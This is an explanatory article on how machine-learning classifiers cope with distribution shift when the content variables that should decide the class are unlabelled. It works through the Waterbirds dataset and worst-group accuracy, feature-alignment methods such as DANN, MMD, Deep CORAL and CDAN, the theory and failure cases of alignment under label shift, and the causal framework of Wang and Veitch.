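# Robustness to distribution shift when the content variables that matter are unlabelled

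## What is labelled, what is not, and why it matters

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. A classifier, a model that assigns each input to a class, often loses accuracy under such a shift. One common reason is that it relies on a property of the input that happened to correlate with the class during training. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example in which a commercial image tagger recognises cows on an alpine pasture but misses cows on a beach, returning only labels such as "water" and "seashore".

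The training data for such a classifier pair each input with a class label but don't record which properties of the input should decide the class. Those properties, whose relation to the class stays stable when conditions change, are the content variables. The other properties that shape the input, such as background, lighting or the make of a scanner, are the style variables, or nuisance variables. A spurious correlation is an association between a style variable and the class that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Content variables are hard to identify from class labels alone because grass, for example, can predict the label "cow" about as well as the animal does.

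### The Waterbirds dataset

Waterbirds is a standard test case for this problem, and it is easy to reason about because it is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The scenes show either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

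A group is the set of examples that share one combination of class and style value, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes of four such groups, which total 4,795 images.

| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
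| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) has the same four numbers with the class names swapped. The original description by Sagawa and colleagues, in which the 56 images show waterbirds on land, is correct.

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly, or 95.0%, but it fails on every image in two of the four groups. A classifier that got only the 56 waterbirds on land wrong would fail on an entire group and still average 98.8%.

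For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the background rule it is 0%. If a test set contains the same four kinds of picture in new proportions, the model's average accuracy on it is a weighted mean of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the worst of them (apart from sampling error). This guarantee does not cover a duck in a snowfield, because none of the groups contains one.

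Measuring accuracy on a rare group requires enough examples of it, so Sagawa and colleagues split each class in the test set evenly between the two backgrounds, which gives 642 waterbirds on land. With the training proportions, that group would have had about 70 images, and an accuracy of 60% on it would have a standard error of about six points instead of two. The background rule gets exactly half of the balanced test set right. Their reported averages would not show this, because they weight each test group by its share of the training set.

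Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled training data. That objective does not favour the bird over the background. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds with ERM, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. They found similar gaps in two datasets that were not synthetic. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise hair colour, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. ERM's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are correlated with contradiction because of the way crowd workers wrote the sentences. Average accuracy was 82.5%, and accuracy on the worst group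 was 65.7%.

### Content and style

Kaddour and colleagues write the distinction down as a model of how the data arise, the style and content decomposition. Let c stand for content, s for style, x for the input and y for the class. Then

x ~ p(x | s, c)  and  y ~ p(y | c).

Content (c) and style (s) together generate the input (x), but only content is relevant to the class (y). A dataset records x and y but not c or s. In Waterbirds, c is the bird, s is the scene and x is the picture. An outside cause links s to c, and this link produces the spurious correlation between scene and class. In nature the cause is where animals live, and in Waterbirds it is a design rule that places 95% of the training birds on a matching background. When the link weakens, the probability of the class given the scene changes, but the probability of the class given the bird stays the same. A classifier that uses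 only content would therefore still work under the new conditions.

The decomposition is an assumption, and pairs of inputs and labels are not enough to confirm it. Kaddour and colleagues warn that unmeasured common causes can make it fail, for instance in medical imaging. It also assumes that content determines the class, but in many real problems the class influences the input, as when a disease produces the marks on a scan. If everything in the input is an effect of the class, nothing in the input meets a definition of content as "the causes of the class".

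A definition in terms of prediction avoids this trouble. It uses domains, which are conditions under which people collect data, such as one hospital or one camera (many papers say "environment"). *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines a content feature as one that predicts the class about as well as the whole input does in every domain, and for which the probability of the class given the feature is the same in all domains. For an environmental feature, the paper's term for style, that probability differs between at least two domains. The definition doesn't depend on the direction of cause and effect, but that direction still matters when deciding what a classifier should hold constant.

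Whether a property is content depends on what the classifier is for, so it can't be determined from the images alone. If the task in Waterbirds were to classify the scene instead of the bird, the background would be the content of the same 4,795 pictures. Style can also be part of the object, and the surroundings can be informative. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) points out that misleading features can be on the object itself, as facial attributes are, and that people also use context to recognise things.

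### Which labels are missing

"Unlabelled" can refer to several gaps in the data. The gap that defines this problem is the absence of content labels, which would record, for each example, the properties that should decide the class, such as a bird's outline or the shape of its bill. Waterbirds is unusual because its makers had outlines of every bird and used them to cut the birds out, so researchers who test methods on it are withholding information that exists.

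Style labels record the property that misleads the classifier, such as the background. With both style and class labels, researchers can form the groups and compute worst-group accuracy. To get style labels, someone must identify the misleading style variable and then annotate the examples, which Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues consider impractical for a large dataset.

Domain labels are often easy to get, because a file usually carries a record of the hospital or camera it came from. They are also coarse, so if two hospitals differ in both their scanners and the age of their patients, the label doesn't separate these differences. Domain labels still carry information that is lost when data from different domains are pooled. Kaddour and colleagues explain that cows may appear with grass in pictures from alpine pastures but not in pictures from beaches, and that anyone who shuffles the two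 collections together can no longer check whether the association holds in both.

Class labels, finally, may be absent in the place where they are most needed. The source domain is the one with labelled training data, and the target domain is the one where people will use the model. Distribution shift means that the joint distribution of inputs and classes differs between them:

P(x, y | source) ≠ P(x, y | target).

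In unsupervised domain adaptation, developers train with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, for example scans without diagnoses from a new hospital. In domain generalisation, they train on several domains and want the model to work on a new domain from which they have no data. Waterbirds fits neither description well, because it has no domain labels and its test images come from the same four groups as its training images, but in different proportions.

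Every approach to the problem puts something in the place of the missing content labels.

| Approach | What stands in for content labels |
|---|---|
| Align feature distributions | Domain labels; in adaptation, unlabelled inputs from the target domain |
| Use a causal model | Domain or style labels, plus an assumption about what causes what |
| Train on matched pairs | Inputs with the same content and different style, or edits that leave the content alone |
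| Pay for extra labels | Style labels on the training set or on a small balanced set |
| Infer the hidden groups | The assumption that a first model's behaviour gives the rare groups away |
| Keep several classifiers | Unlabelled inputs on which the cues disagree, and some means of choosing afterwards |
| Train as usual on broad data | The variety of the training data |

A method that needs no style labels for training may still need them when developers choose which trained version of the model to use. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list CelebA results for Just Train Twice, a method that trains without group labels. It reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group when group labels on a validation set guided the choice of model, and 40.6% when they did not. Waterbirds makes this choice easier than it would usually be, because its validation set has the same balanced backgrounds as its test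 set. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that developers who split off part of their own skewed data for validation would find tuning harder and noisier.

### How content and style go together in training

How well a learner can do with class labels alone depends on how often content and style indicate different classes in the training data, and on whether those examples are labelled correctly.

If content and style agree on every training example, the labelled data cannot distinguish a rule based on one from a rule based on the other. For example, removing the 240 mismatched pictures from Waterbirds leaves 4,555 on which a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background both make no errors. More data of the same kind would not separate them. Similarly, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues note that if cows appear only on grass, it is unclear whether the label "cow" refers to the animal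 or to the grass. The rule a network learns then depends on the training procedure. The paper argues that training tends to favour the simpler solution, and the colour or texture of grass is simpler than the appearance of a cow. Selecting the rule based on the cow requires information or an assumption from outside the labelled data.

If the 240 pictures are put back and every class label is correct, the bird rule is right on all 4,795 images and the background rule on 95% of them, so the bird rule fits best. With unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible model that minimised its average error would have to match it. But with only 240 exceptions to the background rule, a large network can also fit the training set by using the background for most pictures and memorising the exceptions one by one.

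Sagawa and colleagues got similar results. Their network classified every training image correctly, including those in the rarest group, but scored 60.0% on the worst group in the test set. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it averaged 93.8% and scored 6.7% on the worst group, close to the score of the background rule. More pictures of ducks in forests would help here, because exceptions are harder to memorise when there are more of them.

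Noisy class labels can change what the best fit is. Suppose that the recorded class is wrong for a fraction η of the birds, and that the background matches the recorded class except in a fraction ρ of the pictures. To keep the sum simple, let the two classes be equally common and the two kinds of mismatch independent of each other once the recorded class is fixed. When the bird points to one class and the background to the other, the odds that the recorded class follows the bird are

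(1 − η)ρ : η(1 − ρ).

When the bird and the background disagree, the recorded label is more likely to match the background if η is larger than ρ. With ρ at 5%, as in Waterbirds, and 10% of the labels wrong, the odds that it matches the bird rather than the background are 0.045 to 0.095. Scored against the recorded labels, the bird rule reaches 90% and the background rule 95%, and no classifier can score higher than one that always follows the background. More data of this kind would not change that. With 1% of the labels wrong, the label is more likely to match the bird, so style no longer changes the predicted class, but it still affects the best fit. A model with well-calibrated probabilities should give the bird's class 84% when the background disagrees and more than 99.9% when it agrees.

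Label noise alone does not have this effect. If the background depended only on the real bird, it would not help anyone who could see the bird clearly to guess the recorded label. The background has to follow the recorded label, as in the calculation above. (A picture too poor to show the bird has a similar effect, because the scene then helps in guessing what the bird is.) A background that follows noisy labels does not fit the style and content decomposition, in which style is linked to the class only through content. It also violates Liu and colleagues' condition that content predict the label as well as the whole input does. Proofs that start from either definition therefore exclude this case by assumption.

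Most labels in Waterbirds are correct, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that some land birds were labelled "waterbird" because of similar species names, and that some background scenes already had another bird in them. They corrected the labels and removed the pictures with several birds. Ordinary training then reached 80.8% on the worst group, compared with 60% in the original paper. Part of that rise may come from different training settings, since they compared their result with the published figure and did not report a run of their own on the old data. Even so, a Waterbirds score evidently reflects the quality of the labels as well as how much the model relies on backgrounds. Hill and colleagues mention the errors but keep the standard labels, so their results are comparable with earlier ones but are affected by the same errors.

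These errors resemble the noisy case in that the label and background usually match each other but not the bird. The makers chose each background by the recorded class, so a land bird labelled "waterbird" usually appears over water. Someone who looks only at the recorded class and the background cannot distinguish such a picture from a correctly labelled duck on a lake.

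## Aligning feature distributions across domains

Unlabelled images from a second domain show which properties change between domains, though not which ones should decide the class. For example, if a new hospital's scanner makes darker images, the difference is visible without any diagnoses. Alignment methods use such differences to train a network whose representation, the features it computes before the final classifying layer, has the same distribution in the source and target domains. A classifier using those features must still predict the source labels.

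With source labels, we can check how a classifier behaves on the features that source inputs produce. The argument for alignment is that if target inputs produce the same features in the same proportions, the classifier's accuracy should carry over to the target domain. A feature that reveals the domain, such as overall brightness, also looks more like style than content. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, therefore argue for features that "cannot discriminate between the training (source) and test (target) domains". This approach needs no target labels, and nobody has to name the style variable.

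### The Ben-David bound

The theory behind this argument comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider two classes and a fixed family of classifiers. For every classifier h in the family, and apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The left side is the target error, which is what matters but which we cannot measure without target labels. The source error ε_S(h) is easy to estimate from the labelled data.

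The divergence d(S, T) compares the inputs of the two domains without using labels. Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in the family.

The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves. If no classifier does well in both domains, λ is large and the bound does not guarantee low target error. Estimating λ requires target labels.

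For the proof, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½ d(S, T). They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so the source disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

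In practice, researchers approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Ganin and colleagues estimate it as 2(1 − 2e), where e is the classifier's error on held-out data. The estimate is 2 when the classifier separates the domains perfectly and 0 when it does no better than chance.

Alignment reduces the divergence by changing the features. The bound then applies to classifiers that see only the new features, so λ becomes the lowest joint error achievable from them. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case for adaptation, which is reasonable when the inputs are fixed. But a network that learns its own features can raise λ while lowering the divergence, and unlabelled target data would not reveal the increase.

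A low divergence is not necessary for good transfer either. Ganin and colleagues discuss features from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies. On product reviews, these features improved transfer even though they made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did. This is consistent with the theory, since an upper bound on the error can rise while the error falls, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to contradict it. The result shows that the divergence is an unreliable guide to target accuracy.

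### The common objective

Most alignment methods minimise the same kind of sum:

classification loss on source data + α × distance between source features and target features.

These methods differ in how they measure the distance between feature distributions. The weight α sets the trade-off between low classification loss and close alignment. Sun and Saenko (2016) point out in *Deep CORAL* that minimising the distance alone would be useless, because a network could match the features perfectly by mapping every input to a single point, which would leave no information about the class.

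A heavy weight on the alignment penalty can make a network lose information about the class even when some useful features have the same distribution in every domain. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, ran a small simulation in which class and domain are independent coin flips. The network receives three noisy features, one driven by the class, one by the domain and one by both. With a weight of 10, a classifier could no longer recover the domain from the representation (50% accuracy), but class accuracy was only 54.2%. They attribute the loss to a strong correlation between class and domain. However, the two are independent in their equations, and the feature driven by the class alone would give 69% accuracy without revealing anything about the domain, so most of the loss was avoidable.

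The same objective is also used for domain generalisation, by computing the distance between pairs of training domains. Theory supports this use less strongly. Chevalley and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, features that match across the training domains are not guaranteed to match in a new one.

### Training against a domain classifier

Ganin and colleagues measure the distance with a second classifier trained alongside the first. Their domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) has a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier. Each training step goes as follows.

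1. The feature extractor computes features for a batch of inputs, half from the source and half from the target.
2. The label predictor classifies the source half, and its weights move to reduce the classification loss.
3. The domain classifier predicts the domain of every input in the batch, and its weights move to reduce the domain loss.
4. Both losses send gradients back to the feature extractor. A gradient reversal layer multiplies the domain gradient by −1 on the way.

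The reversal layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass. Its only effect is a changed sign in the update of the feature extractor's weights θ, where μ is the step size:

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_class/∂θ − α ∂L_domain/∂θ).

The feature extractor thus moves towards features that help classification and away from those that help the domain classifier. Without the changed sign, training would make the domains easier to separate. Because the domain classifier's signal is noisy early on, α starts at 0 and rises as 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. It reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and is close to 1 by halfway. The domain classifier is not used after training.

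The main image results use digits and traffic signs. MNIST contains handwritten digits on a plain background, MNIST-M contains the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs.

| Source → target | No adaptation | DANN | Trained on labelled target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
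| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Synthetic signs → real signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

MNIST-M suits alignment well because the background changes while the digits and their frequencies stay the same. But DANN did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of about 25% when adapting from MNIST to SVHN. On reviews of four kinds of product, DANN beat an ordinary network of the same design by an average of only 0.2 percentage points across the twelve source-target pairs.

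### Matching statistics directly

A domain classifier that learns during training can make the process unstable, so other methods compute the distance with a fixed formula. One such formula is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed to test whether two samples come from different distributions. It looks for a smooth function whose average differs as much as possible between the samples. The set of allowed functions has to be rich enough to detect any difference, but restricted enough for a finite sample to give a good estimate. Functions built from a kernel k, a measure of similarity between two points, meet both needs. If z and z′ are source features and u and u′ are target features, then

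MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2 E[k(z, u)].

The maximum mean discrepancy is zero when pairs from different domains are on average as similar as pairs from the same domain. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, this happens only if the two distributions are identical.

*Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) adds a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty with several kernels to an image network. The method freezes the early layers, which detect general patterns, fine-tunes the middle layers on the source labels, and applies the penalty to the last layers, which are the most specific to the task.

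Deep CORAL, short for correlation alignment, uses a simpler statistic. It compares the covariance matrices of the source and target features, C_S and C_T, which record how strongly each feature varies and how features vary together. With d features the loss is

‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²),

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Sun and Saenko tested it on Office, a collection of 31 kinds of office object in product pictures, webcam images and images from a better camera. Average accuracy over the six pairs of domains was 70.1% without adaptation, 71.3% with the MMD method and 72.1% with Deep CORAL. In one pair they also measured the covariance distance when the penalty was off. It grew to more than 100 times its value under the penalty, so training on source labels alone had pulled the domains apart.

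Two sets of features can have the same covariances but differ in their averages or in the shapes of their distributions. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that the method captures only second-order statistics. A finer statistic such as MMD also captures these other differences, but it cannot help if perfectly aligned features are themselves misleading.

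### Perfect alignment with the classes swapped

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case where this happens. Source inputs are uniform on (−1, 0), with class 0 up to −½ and class 1 above it. Target inputs are uniform on (1, 2), with class 1 below 3/2 and class 0 at or above it. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 3/2" makes no errors in either domain, so the best joint error λ is 0.

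Now let the feature be x + 1 for source inputs and x − 1 for target inputs. Both domains become uniform on (0, 1), and no domain classifier can beat chance. But the source input −0.2, which has class 1, and the target input 1.8, which has class 0, both get the feature 0.8. The same conflict occurs everywhere on the interval. Whatever class a classifier assigns to a feature value, it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so for every classifier

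ε_S + ε_T = 1.

A classifier with no source errors is wrong on every target input. The Ben-David bound still holds, but only because λ, the lowest combined source and target error that any classifier in the hypothesis class can achieve, has risen from 0 to 1.

Mapping each target input x to 2 − x instead of x − 1 would have worked. The features in both domains are again uniform on (0, 1), but the input 1.8 now gets the feature 0.2, where source inputs also have class 0, and a single classifier is correct on both domains. Both maps give zero divergence and allow zero source error, so the training objective does not favor the second. Choosing it requires target labels or an assumption about how the domains correspond.

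The example is artificial, but a similar one can be built from Waterbirds with ordinary features. In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of the birds are waterbirds and 26% of the scenes show water. A target domain could have the same two percentages but pair birds and scenes at random. Features that record only the scene would then have the same distribution in both domains, and a classifier using them would have a source error of 5% and a target error of about 37%. Features that record only the bird would align equally well and allow a classifier to make no errors in either domain. Features that record both would not align, because the frequency of each combination differs between the domains. Alignment therefore pushes the network to drop either the bird or the scene, but does not determine which. That depends on the 240 source images in which the bird and scene do not match, as it does in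 ordinary training.

Alignment helps more when the distribution of the style variable changes between domains. If half the target scenes showed water and the share of waterbirds stayed at 23%, features that record the scene would no longer have the same distribution in both domains, so the penalty would favour features that record the bird.

### When class frequencies change

This effect reverses when class frequencies differ between domains. Suppose 50% of patients in the source hospital have a disease and 10% in the target hospital do. A feature that records the disease perfectly then has a different distribution in each hospital, so the alignment penalty discourages the model from encoding this content.

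A classifier's predictions depend only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both hospitals, the classifier must predict the disease equally often in both. With zero source error, it predicts the disease for 50% of source patients, and so for 50% of target patients. Only 10% of target patients have the disease, so at least 40% of all target patients receive a false positive, and collecting more data cannot bring the target error below 40%.

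Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind. Let d_JS be the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Write Y_S and Y_T for the distributions of classes in the two domains, and Z_S and Z_T for the distributions of features. If the classes differ at least as much as the features do, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))².

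Better alignment shrinks the second distance, which raises the minimum joint error. The bound is often loose. For the two hospitals it gives 7%, far below the 40% that follows from counting. For the example with swapped classes it gives 0 because both domains have equal numbers of each class, but the actual joint error is 1. Equal class frequencies therefore don't guarantee that alignment is safe.

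Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets whose class frequencies differ. Accuracy on the target data rose for fewer than ten iterations and then declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

Label shift is a change in class frequencies that leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. Chevalley and colleagues justify matching whole distributions with a causal graph that rules out label shift, because in that graph the domain is independent of the class.

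### Aligning within classes

Defenders of alignment reply that the mistake is to match all features at once. Images of sick patients should match across hospitals, and so should images of healthy patients, while the proportions may differ. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, state this as a condition on the features Z. Generalised label shift holds if, for every class y,

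P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y).

Ordinary label shift assumes that the raw inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, which is unrealistic when one domain contains drawings and the other photographs. Generalised label shift assumes this only of the learned features, and the features of a perfect classifier can satisfy it whatever the class frequencies. When this holds, the sum of a classifier's source and target errors is at most twice its error on the worst source class, so a classifier that makes no source errors also makes no target errors.

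An earlier method, the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), gives the domain classifier information about classes. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, argue that an ordinary domain classifier can overlook a mismatch when the features form many clusters, one or more for each class. CDAN multiplies the features by the predicted probability of each class and passes all the products to the domain classifier. If the predicted probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the domain classifier receives three copies of the features, scaled by those numbers, and can compare the domains class by class. With a standard image network, average accuracy on Office was 76.1% without adaptation, 82.2% with DANN and 86.6% with CDAN. On Office-Home, a harder collection with 65 classes, the figures were 46.1%, 57.6% and 63.8%.

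The method is still in use. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) applies it to sound recordings, where the recording device is the style variable, and reports closer alignment than with DANN. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) uses it for the same reason Long and colleagues gave. Both keep the 2017 design, using the classifier's predictions in place of the target classes.

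CDAN does not solve the problem of changed class frequencies. Its predictions are a function of its features, so if the features have identical distributions in both domains, the products of features and predictions do too, and the domain classifier cannot distinguish the domains. It would therefore miss the error in the example with swapped classes. CDAN's advantage must come from cases where the match is still imperfect. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues to CDAN and to any number of classes.

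Their remedy is to weight each source example by P_T(y)/P_S(y), the frequency of its class in the target divided by the frequency of that class in the source. They then require the target features to match the weighted source features. For the two hospitals, the weights are 0.2 for sick patients and 1.8 for healthy ones.

The classifier's predictions can help estimate the unknown class frequencies in the target. Suppose generalised label shift holds and the classifier is right for 90% of each class in the source. If the disease frequency in the target is 10%, the classifier predicts the disease for 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18% of target patients. With these error rates, only a disease frequency of 10% would produce that 18%. With many classes, the same calculation uses the full confusion matrix from the source.

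To test this, Tachet des Combes and colleagues skewed several benchmarks by keeping only 30% of the source images in half of the classes. On VisDA, where the source images are computer renderings and the target images are photographs, accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Original class balance | Skewed source |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| DANN with estimated weights | 63.5% | 60.2% |
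| DANN with true weights | 64.2% | 62.1% |

The skew removed most of DANN's benefit, and reweighting restored most of it. Only the class balance of the source changed, so this result is more direct evidence for the theory than the digit experiments of Zhao and colleagues. The figures are the best test accuracies at any point in training, and choosing that point requires target labels. This probably inflates plain DANN's results in particular, since its accuracy on skewed digits peaked early and then fell.

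### Why the target labels have to be guessed

Aligning features within each class requires class labels for the target inputs, which are unavailable in unsupervised adaptation. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, observe that without these labels one cannot directly minimise the difference between domains in how class depends on features. The usual substitute is a pseudo-label, the class that the current model predicts for a target input.

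Wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce themselves. Suppose a model trained on Waterbirds relies on the background and labels a target-domain image of a duck in a forest "landbird". Alignment within the predicted classes then pulls the duck's features towards those of source landbirds. This makes the model more confident in the wrong label in the next round, which pulls the features further.

Long and colleagues try to limit the harm by giving uncertain predictions less influence. They weight each example by 1 + e^(−H), where H is the entropy of its predicted probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The weight is 2 for a fully confident prediction and falls to 1 + 1/C when all C classes look equally likely, so even the least confident prediction keeps more than half the influence of the most confident one. They found that the weights tracked correctness well on Office, where the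 weighting raised average accuracy from 86.6% to 87.7%. However, it does not protect against confident errors, which a strong spurious correlation is likely to cause.

Wang and Mao give a similar warning based on theory. If the model assigns zero probability to a target input's true class, the pseudo-label term in their upper bound on target error becomes infinite, even if the overall feature distributions match perfectly. The bound then no longer limits the target error, though the error may still be small.

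Estimated class weights have the same weakness. Suppose that training in the hospital example starts with equal weights and reaches zero source error and perfect alignment. The model then predicts the disease for 50% of target patients. Because there are no source errors to correct for, the estimated target frequency is also 50%, so the weights stay equal and the target error stays at 40% or more. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that re-estimating the weights leaves them unchanged whenever they produce perfect alignment and zero source error, and acknowledge that these need not be the true weights.

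They also give a condition that rules this out. If the features fall into separate regions, one for each class, and the regions are the same in both domains, then matching the target to the correctly weighted source aligns each class. Checking this condition in the target domain would again require target labels. In their experiment on skewed digits, the unadapted model already classified about three quarters of the target images correctly. From that starting point, the estimated weights moved steadily towards the true ones but did not quite reach them.

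## Using a causal model to choose what to hold constant

Aligning features across whole domains conflicts with aligning them within each class when class frequencies change, as in the example of the two hospitals. Supporters of the causal approach argue that the right requirement depends on how the data are generated.

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, point out that researchers use the word "invariant" for several incompatible things. Apart from methods that edit the inputs, they list four requirements:

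- the features have the same distribution in every domain;
- the features have the same distribution in every domain within each class;
- the probability of each class given the features is the same in every domain;
- one classifier on top of the features is the best possible in every domain.

None of the methods built on these requirements consistently beats ordinary training on benchmarks of real shifts. Wang and Veitch observe that many papers apply such methods without considering the causal structure of the problem.

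### A causal model of domain shift

The main example is a screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the blood vessels of the retina. Eleven clinics in Thailand used a neural network to detect the disease in photographs of patients' eyes, and the network's performance differed between clinics. Possible reasons include room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Lighting changes the photograph but does not cause the disease. Lighting and the disease can still be associated, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight.

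Wang and Veitch call their model of such cases Causally Invariant with Spurious Associations (CISA). The style variables Z influence the input X but do not cause the class Y. An unobserved common cause U links Z to Y, and domains differ only in the distribution of U:

P_e(X, Y) = ∫ P₀(X, Y, Z | U) P_e(U) dZ dU.

Here e is the domain, and P₀ describes the mechanisms that all domains share. X⊥ is the part of the input that would stay the same if Z changed, such as a damaged vessel in the photograph. The training data need domain labels, but not labels for Z or X⊥.

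This resembles the decomposition into content and style, but X⊥ need not have a stable relation to the class, so in some problems it is not content.

### What stays constant in each graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Wang and Veitch prove that every problem that fits CISA belongs to one of three families of graphs. If E is the domain, the path that matters in each family is:

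- anti-causal: E → U → Y → X⊥
- confounded descendant: E → U → X⊥ → Y
- confounded outcome: E → U → Y ← X⊥

Two rules determine what stays constant. Fixing a variable in the middle of a chain stops association from passing through it. Where two arrows meet head to head, no association passes unless we fix the variable they point to. The remaining paths in these graphs all contain such a meeting point, either among the style variables or in the part of the input they affect, so we can ignore them.

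Retinal screening is anti-causal, because the disease produces the damage seen in the photograph. Holding disease status constant blocks the path between the clinic and the vessel damage, so P(X⊥ | Y) is the same in every clinic. The overall share of patients with damaged vessels still changes with the share who are sick.

In the confounded-descendant example, a hospital predicts a disease from many medical tests, some of which reflect the disease's causes and others its effects. Patient demographics also influence the tests, in ways that differ between hospitals. X⊥ then consists of the direct causes of the disease. Fixing them blocks the path, so P(Y | X⊥) is constant across hospitals.

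In the confounded-outcome example, a website predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful. Upbeat writers produce different text, and upbeat readers are quicker to call a review helpful. People who discuss books may be more upbeat than people who discuss electronics. The arrows meet at the helpfulness label Y, so P(X⊥) is constant as long as Y is not fixed, since fixing Y opens the path.

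Some invented numbers show how different these cases are. Suppose vessel damage is visible in 90% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones, and 50% of patients are sick in one clinic and 10% in another. For the tests, suppose a risk factor raises the chance of disease from 5% to 30%, and 50% of patients have the risk factor in one hospital and 10% in another. For the reviews, suppose 40% are detailed in each category, and readers mark as helpful 82% of detailed book reviews and 42% of brief ones, but 58% of detailed electronics reviews and 18% of brief ones.

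| Feature and class | Share with the feature | Share with the feature within the class | Share in the class among those with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel damage, sick | 48% and 14% | **90% and 90%** | 95% and 67% |
| Risk factor, sick | 50% and 10% | 86% and 40% | **30% and 30%** |
| Detailed review, helpful | **40% and 40%** | 57% and 68% | 82% and 58% |

Each row has one constant quantity, in a different column each time. For an anti-causal problem, the matching penalty is the distance between the domains' feature distributions within each class, summed over classes. For a confounded outcome, it is the distance between whole feature distributions, which domain-adversarial training reduces. For a confounded descendant, it is how much the best classifier differs between domains. In domain generalisation, every training domain has class labels, so alignment within classes does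 not need the guessed labels that make it risky in unsupervised adaptation.

The wrong penalty can discard content, as matching whole distributions would in the two-hospital example. Wang and Veitch warn that a mismatched penalty may even increase reliance on style.

Even the right penalty does not guarantee good predictions. With a confounded descendant, the best classifier based on X⊥ is the same everywhere. In an anti-causal problem, a classifier's error rate within each class stays the same, but its average error rate depends on class frequencies. A classifier that errs on 10% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones has an average error rate of 6% when half the patients are sick and 2.8% when a tenth are. With a confounded outcome, there is no general guarantee, because the relation between X⊥ and the class can change arbitrarily.

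As evidence, Wang and Veitch cite the finding of Tachet des Combes and colleagues that aligning distributions within classes works better than aligning whole distributions. Wang and Veitch attribute this to the benchmarks being anti-causal, but they offered this explanation after the results were known.

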